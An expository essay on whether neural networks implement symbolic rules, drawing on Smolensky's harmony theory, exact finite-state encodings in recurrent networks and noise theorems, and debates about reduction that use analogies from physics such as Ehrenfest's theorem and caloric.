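Riley and Smolensky took the five laws, listed every combination of changes that each law allows, and made an atom for each combination, so the network did not learn any physics. Since they used the laws to decide which states would have the highest harmony, it is not surprising that those states obey the laws. The model shows that soft constraints can produce behaviour that hard rules describe well, but it gives us no reason to expect that a network trained on examples will end up with constraints like these.

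A critic could also say that the program still contains rules, since Riley and Smolensky call the atoms "rules" in their 1984 paper. Each atom is a tiny fragment of a law, and the program applies 65 of them together and probabilistically instead of one at a time. The features are much easier to interpret than those of most trained networks because the designers gave every circuit quantity its own pair of units.

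Harmony theory includes a learning procedure. It strengthens an atom whenever its pattern appears in the environment and weakens it whenever the pattern appears while the network runs without input. Smolensky proved that the strengths converge to the right values when the designer supplies the features and the list of patterns, but he had no such proof for networks that develop their own features. He also suggested that physics students become experts by gradually building networks like this one, until they can solve in a single cooling a problem that used to take several. He had not yet tested this in a simulation.

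The network also handles only one circuit. It has no general version of Ohm's law for all resistors, so the designers had to store the law three times. In *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, Smolensky (2012) extended the approach to formal languages. He showed that a language defined by rewriting rules, such as "replace S with A followed by B", can also be defined as the set of structures with the highest harmony, and that a network with random updates can find the states of highest harmony. The designer still derives the constraints from the grammar, so we still don't know what learning would produce.

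### Rooms and schemas

Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, built a network whose constraints came from data instead of laws. They asked two people to imagine kitchens, offices, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms, and to say which of 40 descriptors applied to each, such as "oven", "sofa" or "very small". This gave them 80 descriptions. The network has one unit for each descriptor, and they set the weight between units i and j with a formula:

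wᵢⱼ = ln [ P(both) × P(neither) / ( P(only i) × P(only j) ) ]

For example, suppose two items appear together in 16 room descriptions, each appears once without the other, and neither appears in the remaining 62. The weight between them is ln(16 × 62), or about 6.9, so each item strongly supports the other. Items that rarely appear together get a negative weight.

When the researchers switched on the units for "ceiling" and "oven" and let the network climb to the nearest peak of a function much like harmony, it also switched on the units for a stove, a sink, a refrigerator and the rest of a typical kitchen. The 40 units have about a trillion on-off combinations, but starting from "ceiling" and one other descriptor, the network always settled into one of five, one for each type of room. In psychology, a schema is a stored outline of a typical situation, with defaults for whatever isn't mentioned.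 The network seems to have five schemas, although its weights contain no separate entry for any room.

The description works less well when the input is unusual. With both "bed" and "sofa" switched on, the network settled into a large bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. We could say that it used the bedroom schema with some changes, or that it mixed two schemas, and nothing in the network determines which description is right. Rumelhart and colleagues accept this and treat talk of schemas as an approximation, which is close when a group of units strongly activate one another and poor when the connections are loose.

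In harmony theory, the looseness comes from differences between the atoms that make up a schema. If the atoms all have identical connections, we can replace them with a single number, their average activation, and still calculate H exactly. But real kitchens differ, so their atoms do too. Suppose one atom expects a stove and an oven, and another expects a stove and a microwave. The room has a stove and an oven but no microwave, κ is 0, and only one of the two atoms is active. The average activation is one half whichever atom is active, but H is 1 if it's the first and 0 if it's the second. We can't tell these states apart from the average activation of the "kitchen" schema, even though the network is far more likely to be in the first.

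## When a continuous network follows a discrete rule exactly

The circuit laws described Riley and Smolensky's network only under favourable conditions, and schemas only ever described it approximately. Other networks follow a rule without errors, although their activations are continuous and never exactly equal the values in the rule. This is possible because a symbol can correspond to a region of activations instead of a single value.

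### A one-unit memory

The smallest example is a single unit that stores one bit. It has a connection of weight 2 to itself and receives an input u at each step:

x′ = tanh(2x + u)

Here x is the current activation and x′ is the next one. The function tanh has the same S shape as the logistic function but runs from −1 to 1. When u is 0, x stays the same if it is 0.96, 0 or −0.96. Zero is unstable, so if x starts at 0.01, it roughly doubles at each step until it levels off at 0.96. The values 0.96 and −0.96 are attractors, meaning states (or sets of states) towards which nearby states move. Every positive starting value leads to 0.96 and every negative one to −0.96, so the sign of x can serve as the stored bit.

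If x is at least 0.71 and the input u varies but never falls below −0.53, then 2x + u is at least 0.89. Since tanh(0.89) is 0.711, the next activation is also at least 0.71, and so is every later one. The same argument works with the signs reversed. So once x has settled beyond 0.71 in either direction, no sequence of inputs of size 0.53 or less can change its sign. "Keep the bit" is exactly true within this range, although x itself can still change. For instance, if u stays at −0.5, x drifts from 0.96 down to about 0.80 and remains there.

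The limit is about 0.533. The slope of tanh(2x + u) at a fixed point x is 2(1 − x²), which equals 1 when x is about 0.707. A steady input u of about −0.533 puts the upper fixed point there, and with any stronger negative input the upper attractor no longer exists.

An input beyond the limit can break the rule if it lasts long enough. A single input of −0.6 lowers x from 0.96 to 0.87, and x recovers if the next inputs are 0. If the input stays at −0.6, x falls through 0.81, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.70, and turns negative on the twelfth step. The rule can also fail for small inputs if x hasn't settled. If x is 0.1, an input of −0.3 makes it negative at once.

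### Regions that stand for symbols

A finite-state machine has a limited number of states, a starting state and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. Carrying in school addition is a machine with two states, "carry 0" and "carry 1". To compare a network with a machine, we partition the network's state space, the set of all its possible activation vectors, into regions that each stand for one machine state. The regions can leave gaps. For the one-unit memory, they are x ≥ 0.71 and x ≤ −0.71, and the values between them stand for no machine state.

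Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000), in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*, set out conditions under which a network behaves exactly like a given machine. The regions must not overlap, the network must start in the region for the machine's starting state, and every point in a region must produce the right output. The most important condition concerns the updates. If the machine moves from state q to state r on symbol s, then

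f_s(X_q) ⊆ X_r

where X_q and X_r are the regions for q and r, and f_s is the network's update when its input is s. In words, every point in the first region must land somewhere in the second. If this holds for every entry in the machine's table, the network can't go wrong on an input of any length, because each step leaves it in a region from which the next step is also correct.

The one-unit memory meets these conditions. An input of 2.89 or more takes x above 0.71 from any starting value, and an input of −2.89 or less takes it below −0.71. We can use the first for "store 1", the second for "store 0", and any input from −0.53 to 0.53 for "keep".

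Carrasco and colleagues point out that designers of digital circuits use the same method, with a forbidden interval between the high values and the low ones. A network that meets the conditions therefore implements its rule in the same sense that an ordinary computer does. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a network that fails them might still follow the rule exactly if it never visits the points in a region that would lead it to break the rule.

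### Exact carrying at finite strength

Smolensky expected soft preferences to become hard rules as connection strengths grow towards infinity. In the three-unit adding network, the carry rule becomes exact long before that. The table shows what happens when a carry from a column that adds to ten must pass through a series of columns that add to nine.

| Weights | Bias | Where the carry is lost |
|---|---|---|
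| 3 | −29 | At the second nine |
| 6 | −58 | At the fourth nine |
| 9 | −87 | At the sixteenth nine |
| 12 | −116 | Nowhere |

To prove the last row, let c between 0.9 and 1 stand for a carry, and c between 0 and 0.1 for no carry. A column that adds to ten or more makes the total inside f at least 4, so c becomes at least 0.98. A column that adds to eight or less makes the total at most −8, so c falls below 0.001. In a column that adds to nine, the total is −8 + 12c. If there was a carry, the total is at least 2.8, so c becomes at least 0.94. If there wasn't, the total is at most −6.8, so c becomes about 0.001. In every case c ends in the correct range, so this network carries correctly for numbers of any length.

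The change happens when we multiply the original weights and bias by about 3.1. Below that, c has a single, low attractor in columns of nine, so every carry eventually fades. Above it, a second attractor appears near 1 and keeps the carry from fading. As Smolensky said, c still reaches exactly 1 only in the limit, but the carry rule only requires c to stay in the right region.

An approximation can be hard to recognise from a network's behaviour alone. The network with weights of 9 adds every pair of sixteen-digit numbers correctly, but the rule is still false of it because it gets some sums of seventeen-digit numbers wrong.

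### Building any finite machine

In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) proved that a designer can make a recurrent network exactly follow any finite-state machine that accepts or rejects strings. Their network has one unit for each machine state and one more for the answer. If the machine moves from state q to state r on symbol s, then while the input is s, a weight of +H lets the unit for q switch on the unit for r, and a weight of −H makes the unit for q switch itself off. Every unit has a bias of −H/2, which keeps it low unless another unit switches it on.

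Low units are not quite at 0, which can cause errors. At H = 6.3, a unit that receives no signal has an activation of about 0.04. If fifty states all lead to the same next state on some symbol, the small activations of their units add up to about 2, which is enough to switch on the unit for that next state when it should be off. A larger H makes the low activations much smaller. Omlin and Giles proved that for every machine, some finite H is large enough for the network to classify strings of any length correctly.

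They also tested a randomly generated machine with 100 states on 1,000 random strings, each 1,000 symbols long. The network performed badly at small values of H, improved sharply between 5 and 6, and made no errors above 6.3. A machine's size alone doesn't seem to require stronger connections. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that nearly the same H worked for random machines with 10, 100 and 1,000 states, though they could construct extreme machines for which H had to grow.

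So a network's continuous activations don't imply that it follows rules only approximately. Smolensky's Hypothesis 8c doesn't depend on that inference, because it is specifically about intuition. But the proof covers networks whose designers already know the machine, and it doesn't show whether learning produces anything similar.

### What noise rules out

In a recurrent network, activations feed back into the network. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that if such a network performs a finite-state computation robustly, its state space must be organised to mimic the smallest machine that can do the same computation. Robustly means that the network still gives correct answers when noise of limited size disturbs its activations at every step. The regions for different machine states must therefore be separate, and each must have some width. The result also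 applies to trained networks.

If two strings take the smallest machine to different states, some continuation must get a different answer after one than after the other, because otherwise the machine could have merged those states. The network's activation vectors after the two strings must therefore also differ, by enough that noise can't turn one into the other.

If a network is robust on strings of every length, we can infer from the theorem what the inside of the network must be like. But we need some other way to show that a network is that robust, and testing a finite number of strings isn't enough.

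Casey also concluded that noisy networks can perform only finite-state computations. The proof relied on the claim that a bounded, closed space can hold only finitely many separate regions that each have some width. *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* (Maass and Orponen, 1998) proved the conclusion differently, and its conference version gave a counterexample to Casey's claim. The intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on never overlap, and infinitely many of them fit between 0 and 1. Casey then repaired the proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998). The conclusion is plausible because noise of a fixed size gives every region a minimum width, and only finitely many regions of that width fit in a bounded space.

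Without noise, a network can recognise patterns that no finite-state machine can. To check that a run of a's is followed by equally many b's, it could halve an activation at each a, double it at each b, and test whether it returns to its starting value. A finite-state machine would need a separate state for every possible count. But after fifty a's, the activation is less than a trillionth of its starting value, so even very slight noise destroys the count. Maass and Orponen proved that every such scheme fails under noise if the state space is bounded, the noise has a reasonably smooth probability distribution, and the network must be right with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin on strings of every length. Under these conditions, a finite-state machine can recognise any set of strings that the network can.

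That machine may be too large to be a useful description. A network of 1,000 units that each reliably hold one bit can have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, far too many to list. The theorem is therefore compatible with Smolensky's view that exact descriptions in terms of concepts are generally intractable.

The type of noise also matters. Maass and Orponen showed that for every language a finite machine can recognise, some network recognises it perfectly as long as the noise stays below a certain size. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, and Maass and Sontag proved that a network subject to it can't even recognise the strings that begin with 0. The network has to store one bit until the string ends, and the noise may flip that bit at any step. If the chance of a flip is one in a million per step, the bit is correct after a million steps only about 57 per cent of the time. Computer memory also suffers occasional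 random faults, so this limit applies to physical devices generally and gives no special reason to call a network's rules approximate.

### Extracting a machine from a trained network

Researchers began trying to extract finite-state machines from trained networks around 1990. They ran a network on many strings, recorded its activation vectors and grouped nearby vectors into cells or clusters. They treated each group as a state and noted which states followed it after each input symbol.

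These machines often worked well, sometimes better than the networks they came from. Carrasco and colleagues report that a trained network commonly handles strings about as long as those it learned from, but on longer strings its clusters blur and merge and it starts making mistakes. The extracted machine's states can't blur, so it often stays correct. It therefore solves the task well but describes the network only approximately. But Fanelli and Manolios (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that with long enough training a network could become a true finite-state machine because of its attractors.

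Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that an extracted machine can be an artefact of how activation vectors are grouped. Two states of a machine count as the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs, and activation vectors that lie close together need not meet this standard. His example was a three-unit network that outputs A or B depending on the sign of one activation. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, some were producing A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole attractor. Making the groups smaller only delays this. An observer who treats the original cluster as one state will see it lead to different outputs for no apparent reason, and may conclude that the network is a small machine that acts at random.

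Kolen's other example is a point that moves around a circle at constant speed. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is in the right half and "l" if it is in the left, which produces runs of r's and l's of nearly equal length. If we collect such runs from points moving at many different speeds, the resulting language is context-free and, like the language of matched brackets, can't be recognized by any finite-state machine. If the observer divides the circle into three parts instead of two, the language is context-sensitive, which is a still more complex class. The motion is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the observer.

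These examples are a serious problem for anyone who only clusters activations. But neither satisfies the condition that all the points in a region must land in the same region. Some points in the left half of the circle cross to the right at the next check while others stay, and Kolen's cluster of 1,000 points soon straddles the boundary between A and B. Kolen concluded that concepts from information processing make no sense for systems with continuous states. This goes too far, because the one-unit memory has a continuous state and provably stores a bit.

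Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, also questioned whether training produces the clusters at all. He ran an untrained two-unit network with random weights on strings from the Reber grammar, a small finite-state grammar that psychologists use in experiments on learning. The activations formed clusters that matched the states of the grammar, because each update tends to pull states closer together. If every update halves the distance between states, two states that receive the same three symbols end up an eighth as far apart as they started. The last two symbols of a Reber string determine the grammar's state, so the right clusters appear without any learning. Finding them is therefore poor evidence that the network learned the grammar, though this doesn't make a description in terms of those clusters false. Researchers should run the same analysis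 on an untrained network for comparison.

Later methods relied less on a fixed grouping of the network's states. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav adapted an algorithm that learns a machine from queries. It runs the network on chosen strings, builds a candidate machine from the resulting classifications and compares it with a coarse grouping of those states. When the two classify a string differently, the network's classification shows whether to correct the machine or refine the grouping. The method can therefore expose a bad grouping, but finding no more differences doesn't prove that the machine and the network classify every string the same way.

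In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures* (2024), Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues tested the clustering assumption on 1,950 trained networks. They knew the correct machine for each task, so they labelled each activation vector with the machine's state at that moment. They scored each cluster for ambiguity, from 0 if all its vectors had the same label to 1 if it mixed every label equally. In a machine with four states, a cluster split evenly between two of them scores 0.5. For the 59 finite-state languages, clusters generally matched machine states, especially in well-trained networks. The match was substantially worse for context-free languages, such as those with matched brackets. Muškardin and colleagues concluded that clustering is not a reliable way to analyse networks that process natural language.

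Researchers can also look for attractors directly. According to *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), they commonly search a trained network for fixed points and for "slow points", where the state changes very little at each step. An attractor can hold a symbol indefinitely, but a slow point only delays its loss. The adding network with weights of 9 has a slow point near 0.88. There, c loses less than 0.01 per column in columns of nine, so a carry survives fifteen such columns.

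Exact implementation is realistic for small networks on finite-state tasks, and we can sometimes prove it. These results give us little reason to expect it in large networks trained on language. To show that such a network follows a rule exactly, we would have to prove that it maps every point in each region into the right region, in a space with thousands of dimensions. A perfect score on sampled strings is not enough, since the adding network with weights of 9 would also score perfectly on any sample of sixteen-digit sums.

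## The comparison with physics

Engineers use Newton's laws to design bridges, although physicists regard the laws as strictly false. The laws describe bodies that have an exact position and speed at every moment, and in standard quantum mechanics nothing has both. If a theory can be false in this way and still explain why a bridge stays up, perhaps a rule can be absent from a network's equations and still explain what the network does.

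Rumelhart and McClelland likened symbolic models to Newtonian mechanics and networks to quantum theory in 1986, in the first of their volumes on parallel distributed processing. The two physical theories make the same predictions over much of their range, and Newton's is often easier to calculate with because it describes whole objects and leaves out most of their internal structure. Its predictions fail in some situations, but physicists understand when that will happen.

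Smolensky made the comparison central to his 1988 article. In his reply to critics, he explained that he wanted it to show only that a position between implementation and elimination is coherent. He chose Newtonian mechanics because scientists can't do without it, even though some of its basic objects, such as perfectly rigid bodies, can't exist if quantum theory is right. Quantum theory also doesn't implement Newtonian mechanics. If it did, every event we can describe in Newton's terms would obey Newton's laws exactly, but the behavior of electrons doesn't.

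The comparison suggests more accuracy than Smolensky claimed. He expected symbolic programs to approximate a network well when it models conscious rule-following, but only crudely when it models intuition. The quantum corrections to Newton's laws for a cricket ball are far too small for any instrument to detect. So the comparison may show that approximate truth is possible without showing that rules for intuition are anywhere near as accurate as Newton's laws.

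### When a quantum particle obeys Newton's law

A quantum particle's state is a wave function, which gives the probability of finding the particle in each place. From it we can calculate the particle's average position, written ⟨x⟩, and its spread σ, the standard deviation of the position. In 1927 Paul Ehrenfest proved that the average position obeys

m d²⟨x⟩/dt² = ⟨F(x)⟩

where m is the mass, F(x) is the force at position x, and the angle brackets mean an average over the probabilities.

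Ehrenfest's theorem resembles Newton's second law, mass times acceleration equals force, but it uses the average of the force over all the places where the particle might be. Newton's law for a body at ⟨x⟩ would use F(⟨x⟩), the force at the average position. If the particle is equally likely to be at 1 or 3 and the force is x², the average force is 5, but the force at the average position is 4.

For a narrow spread, the two are related by

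⟨F(x)⟩ ≈ F(⟨x⟩) + ½F″(⟨x⟩)σ²

where F″ measures how sharply a graph of the force bends. If the force is constant, or grows in proportion to distance as in an ideal spring, F″ is zero and the average obeys Newton's law exactly, however wide the spread. For an inverse-square force such as gravity, acting along a line, the correction is 3σ²/r² as a fraction of the force, where r is the distance from the centre. It is 3 per cent if the spread is a tenth of the distance, and 3 parts in a trillion if the spread is a millionth of it.

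Newton's law therefore works well for as long as the spread stays small. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a particle with an initial spread of σ₀ has a speed that is uncertain by at least ħ/(2mσ₀), where ħ is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. As time passes, the uncertainty in speed adds to the uncertainty in position. For a free particle that starts with the smallest possible uncertainty,

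σ(t) = √( σ₀² + (ħt / 2mσ₀)² )

The spread has doubled when the second term under the root is three times the first, which happens at t = 2√3 mσ₀²/ħ.

| | Electron | Grain of one microgram |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ kg | 10⁻⁹ kg |
| Initial spread | 0.1 nanometre | 1 micrometre |
| Uncertainty in speed | 580 km per second | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ m per second |
| Time for the spread to double | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ seconds | about a million years |

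We could treat a barely visible grain as a Newtonian particle for longer than our species has existed, but an electron stops behaving like one almost at once. Smolensky's Principle of Approximate Explanation requires this kind of derivation, in which we use the lower-level theory to work out when the higher-level description is approximately true.

Ehrenfest's theorem doesn't guarantee that a particle behaves classically. If a particle has an even chance of reflecting off a barrier, its average position stays near the barrier, but a later measurement will almost certainly find the particle somewhere else. The average still obeys the theorem, but it is no longer a good estimate of where the particle is.

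### Chaos, decoherence and singular limits

The classical limit is less straightforward for chaotic systems, in which small differences grow exponentially. If a spread starts at 10⁻³⁰ of the system's size and doubles at every step, it reaches the size of the whole system in about 100 steps. Starting with a spread a million times smaller adds only about 20 steps.

Hyperion, a moon of Saturn, tumbles chaotically. The physicist Wojciech Zurek estimated that if Hyperion were isolated, its orientation would become thoroughly uncertain in about 20 years, while Michael Berry estimated 37 years. Astronomers don't observe this uncertainty. The usual explanation is decoherence. Sunlight and dust keep striking the moon and carrying away information about its orientation, which suppresses interference between different orientations. What remains behaves like a set of probabilities for ordinary classical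 motions. In 2005, Nathan Wiebe and Leslie Ballentine disputed that decoherence was needed, because they calculated that the quantum probabilities would stay close to the classical ones without it.

Hyperion shows that the accuracy of an approximation can depend on how long a process runs, and perhaps on its surroundings, as well as on the size of the object. Similarly, the accuracy of the carry rule for the adding network with weights of 9 depends on how long the numbers are.

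In some limits, one theory's predictions also fail to converge to the other's. Suppose two beams of light, each of intensity 1, cross and form stripes. A simple theory of light rays predicts an intensity of 2 everywhere, while wave theory predicts that it varies between 0 and 4 across the stripes. As the wavelength shrinks, the stripes get narrower, but the intensity still varies between 0 and 4, so its value at a given point doesn't converge to 2. Only a detector that covers many stripes will measure 2. Berry calls a limit singular when the behavior approaching it differs in kind from the behavior at it, and he argued that singular limits are common where one physical theory reduces to another.

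The philosopher Robert Batterman concluded in 2002 that explaining some phenomena requires both a newer theory and the older one it replaced. Light waves interfere to produce the faint extra bows inside a rainbow, but physicists explain the pattern of these bows using rays, which don't exist according to wave theory. Gordon Belot replied that the rays are only mathematical objects defined from the wave equation. Alisa Bokulich made a related argument in 2008 about atoms in strong magnetic fields. Physicists explain peaks in the light these atoms absorb with the closed orbits that a classical electron would follow. Bokulich holds that the orbits really explain the peaks, although no electron travels along them.

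Neural networks can have a similar borderland, where we use a rule's vocabulary to explain a case in which the rule fails. The carry rule incorrectly predicts the network's answer to 995 + 5, yet the shortest explanation of the network's mistake is that the carry faded as it passed through the nines. On Belot's view, using the rule's vocabulary this way is harmless because we can define "the carry" from the activation of c and then derive its fading from the update equation.

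Joshua Rosaler argued in 2015 that philosophers had paid too much attention to formal limits. Since ħ is constant, it never approaches zero in any real system. For each system that Newtonian mechanics describes well, we need a function that assigns a classical state to each quantum state, such as its average position and momentum. We then have to show that the assigned states follow the classical path closely enough, for as long as the classical description is known to work. This version of reduction is the easiest to apply to networks, because a trained network's weights are also fixed, and we need to know the rule's error at those weights.

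### Applying the mathematics to networks

Part of the mathematics carries over directly from physics. Suppose we describe a group of units by their average input. The average of their outputs is not generally equal to the output for that average input. Two logistic units with inputs of 1 and 3 have an average output of 0.842, but a unit with an input of 2 has an output of 0.881. If the inputs are 1.9 and 2.1, the difference shrinks from 0.039 to 0.0004. As in Ehrenfest's theorem, the error depends on the curvature of a function and the square of the spread of its inputs.

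Purely linear networks, in which each unit's activation is a weighted sum of its inputs, are the counterpart of the case in which Newton's law holds exactly for the average. Smolensky points out that patterns in these networks influence one another by exactly the same kind of law as units do. If the current state is half the pattern for "coffee" plus 0.8 of the pattern for "cup", its effect is half the effect of the "coffee" pattern plus 0.8 of the effect of the "cup" pattern. Linear networks can't compute much, but most other networks pass a weighted sum through a single nonlinear function, so he expects the law for patterns to hold approximately in them.

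This gives us a law about concepts activating one another by degrees, not a rule with conditions and conclusions. Smolensky finds several partial descriptions at the conceptual level: sequences of inferences, schemas, and concepts that activate one another. He says this level "lacks formal unity" and considers that normal for approximate descriptions. But Newtonian mechanics is a single theory that covers both falling apples and the moon, so the comparison makes the symbolic level look more unified than Smolensky thought it was.

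For rules, the limit of strong connections is a better counterpart to the classical limit. If we multiply the adding network's weights and bias by g, a newly produced carry from a column that adds to ten falls short of 1 by 1/(1 + e^g), so we know how quickly the error shrinks, as we do for the wave packet. With strong enough connections, an attractor also keeps the carry near 1 through columns that add to nine, whereas a free wave packet keeps spreading.

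### Systems whose parts are all different

We can do these calculations because someone designed the adding network and it has only three units. Smolensky saw why learned networks would be harder. He imagined asking a physicist to predict the paths of 20 particles in a gas of 10,000, with 10,000 different masses and 500,000 different forces between them, all starting at rest in specified positions. The physicist would probably assume equal masses and random interactions, calculate the average time between collisions, and tell anyone who wanted more to use a computer. Researchers who study networks normally ask this kind of detailed question, because they want to know what a particular pattern of activation will do, given a particular set of unequal weights.

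Even the physics of disordered materials mostly does not describe how one atom responds to its own particular neighbours. The theory of spin glasses, which are magnets with irregular interactions between their atoms, treats those interactions as random numbers drawn from the same distribution and relates that distribution to the properties of the whole material. Physicists have also applied this theory to neural networks.

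Averaging works for a gas because the details it ignores don't affect the result. Swapping the velocities of two identical molecules, for example, doesn't change the pressure. Shuffling a trained network's weights at random would preserve their distribution, but the network would almost certainly lose what it had learned, because that depends on how the weights are arranged, which averaging would normally discard. An approximate higher-level description may still exist, but we can't expect it to follow from large numbers alone, the way the gas laws do.

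A few limits are known for networks that learn. Exact results exist for infinitely wide networks, but they describe the learned function as a whole, not in terms of symbols or rules. William Merrill and colleagues came closer to Smolensky's list in 2021. They proved that as the parameters of a transformer (the design behind most current language models) grow in magnitude, it approaches a network whose units are fully on or off. They also found that the parameters of T5, a language model from Google, grew during training.

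That result gives some reason to expect more discrete behaviour from networks after long training. But we can't infer from it which rules a given network has learned, or how closely the network follows them. We would still need a translation from activations to symbols and a bound on the error over a stated range of inputs. Nobody seems to have derived these for a large trained network, so for now we can use the comparison with physics to decide what to look for, but it is little evidence that we will find it.

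### Bridge laws and the square peg

The philosopher Carol Cleland doubted that the comparison with physics could explain even what Smolensky meant by reduction. Philosophers had usually followed Ernest Nagel, who held that one theory reduces to another if we can deduce its laws from the other theory using bridge laws. Under a bridge law, something has a certain higher-level property if and only if it has a certain lower-level one. In her commentary, Cleland objected that nobody had managed to state bridge laws that would reduce everyday physics to microphysics. If the reduction is obscure in physics, comparing symbols to Newtonian bodies doesn't make the reduction of symbols clearer.

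Nagel's standard is probably too strict, since it excludes cases that almost everyone counts as successful reductions. Galileo held that falling bodies have constant acceleration. Newton's theory implies that gravity weakens with height, so it contradicts Galileo's law, and we can't deduce the law from it. But we can deduce that the acceleration changes by about 3 parts in 100,000 between the top and bottom of a 100-metre tower. This explains why Galileo's law works for towers and fails for satellites.

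Temperature has no single bridge law either. In a simple gas it is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but the radiation in a box with no molecules also has a temperature. John Sutton argues, in his chapter in the volume by Slezak and colleagues, that reductions restricted to one domain are good enough, provided the different realisations of temperature resemble one another. We can likewise say what counts as a carry in one network without saying what a carry is in every possible machine. Even within one network, more than one value can count as a carry, as 0.73 and 0.55 both do in the adding network.

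Cleland's other objection is harder to answer. She borrowed an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a cubical peg 15/16 of an inch wide goes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across, because the peg measures 1.33 inches from corner to corner. We might be able to deduce the same result from the positions of all the particles in the peg and the board, but that would hide the reason. The explanation by shape also applies to pegs of wood, steel or glass. So even if symbols reduce to units, the symbolic level may be the right one for explaining thought, and the two accounts may be compatible.

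Smolensky accepts most of this in his reply. He calls the accounts incompatible only in the sense that if the network's equations are exactly right, the rules are, strictly speaking, wrong. He also expects the higher-level theory to do most of the explaining within its domain. The lower-level theory then shows where that domain ends. For example, the explanation of the peg depends on the peg being rigid, and we need the physics of materials to know that a peg of warm wax might squeeze through.

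### Signatures, contracts and history

Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton found the comparison with physics illuminating but incomplete. They suggested that a person might carry out a symbolic process by carrying out a subsymbolic one, as someone enters a contract by signing their name. The contract is as real as the signature. Similarly, they argued, anyone who says that units explain how the brain runs a symbolic system can't also say that the brain doesn't contain one. They didn't think approximation changed this, since a brain might really have a symbolic system and run it imperfectly.

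Smolensky couldn't see how the suggestion would work. A signature creates a contract because people recognise signatures and act on them, and he asked what could recognise a network's activity as a symbol. One possible answer is the rest of the network. In the adding network with weights of 12, any value of c from 0.9 to 1 has nearly the same effect on the next column. These values therefore act as one symbol in the next update, and nothing has to interpret them. With weights of 3, differences in c carry over to the next column, so the answer is less convincing.

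Woodfield and Morton also thought the comparison left out history. The human capacity to use symbols presumably arose from a new arrangement of older capacities. Such rearrangements are rare in physics but common in biology. For instance, some courtship displays may have evolved from the irrelevant movements that animals make when two instincts conflict.

Training changes a network's weights in ways that reduce its errors, whereas no such process made the moon obey Newton's laws. If all the training examples are correct sums, the rules of addition help to explain why the weights have the values they do. This is a reason to expect some agreement between the network and the rules that doesn't depend on any limit. However, it is only a reason to expect correct answers, which many different processes could produce.

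Higher-level descriptions can also explain what happens at the lower level. In Woodfield and Morton's example, a child eats jelly by moving a hand, head and mouth, and we explain those movements by saying that the child is eating. Newtonian mechanics has no counterpart, because particles don't move in order to make a planet follow its orbit.

### Caloric

People who agree that networks are more accurate than symbolic models can still disagree about whether symbols exist. Stich, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, used a different episode from the history of physics to argue that they don't. Antoine Lavoisier believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, which penetrated bodies in proportion to their temperature. In the 1820s Sadi Carnot worked out principles of steam engines by assuming that caloric flows from hot to cold. The theory made increasingly accurate predictions for many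 years. Scientists then replaced it with the kinetic theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules, and concluded that caloric didn't exist.

Stich's argument has the following steps:

1. Suppose Smolensky is right that the exact laws of thought apply to units, and that laws about symbols are only rough approximations within limits.
2. The symbolic theory is then false, just as classical mechanics is false if quantum mechanics is true.
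3. A false theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but Copernicus didn't show that there were no planets.
4. To decide whether the things in an old theory exist, we have to ask whether the new theory contains anything we could identify them with. There is no agreed test for this, so it takes judgement.
5. Symbols are separate items that a system can add, remove and rearrange. Someone who stops believing that the hippie touched the debutante adds a "not" to a stored sentence, and someone who learns what an echidna is adds a new symbol to memory.
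6. Networks learn such things by adjusting weights throughout, and typically contain no identifiable group of elements that does the work of the sentence or the symbol.
7. So symbols are more like caloric than like planets, and wherever networks turn out to be the better models, symbols don't exist.

Smolensky thought this was a strange lesson to draw from the history of heat. The kinetic theory is the classic example of a lower-level theory supporting and refining a higher-level one, thermodynamics. He admitted that networks were unlikely to produce symbols as solid and stable as those in the traditional view, but he thought this was typical of reduction, where something that looked like a basic substance turns out to be a more abstract product of smaller things.

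The two replies are less opposed than they seem, because Stich was talking about a substance and Smolensky about a theory. Carnot concluded that no engine working between two given temperatures can be more efficient than a reversible one, whatever working fluid it uses. Physicists still accept this and still use the concept of temperature, but they reject his assumption that all the heat entering the engine comes out again, since some of it becomes work. They also no longer believe in caloric, the fluid that heat was supposed to be. Count Rumford had already given a reason to doubt it in 1798, when he reported that boring a cannon with a blunt tool produced heat for as long as the horses kept turning the cannon.

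It would therefore be more useful to ask whether symbols are like caloric or like temperature. The carry in the adding network is fairly clearly like temperature, because we can identify it with c being above one half and derive from the update equation that it does what a carry should in the sums the rule covers. For concepts in a large network, we would have to look. Sutton points out that successful reduction doesn't eliminate anything, because finding out what something consists of is a way of finding out that it exists. Elimination becomes plausible only when attempts at reduction fail. He places Smolensky's view between reduction and elimination. Stich's sixth step thus matters most, and it is an empirical claim that may be true of some networks but not others.

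### Beliefs in a small network

William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon developed the argument in 1990 with a network of their own. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and they trained it to classify each of 16 sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more. The weights of the two networks differed throughout, so the extra sentence was not visible as an addition to the first network's weights. In each network, all the weights helped to store every sentence.

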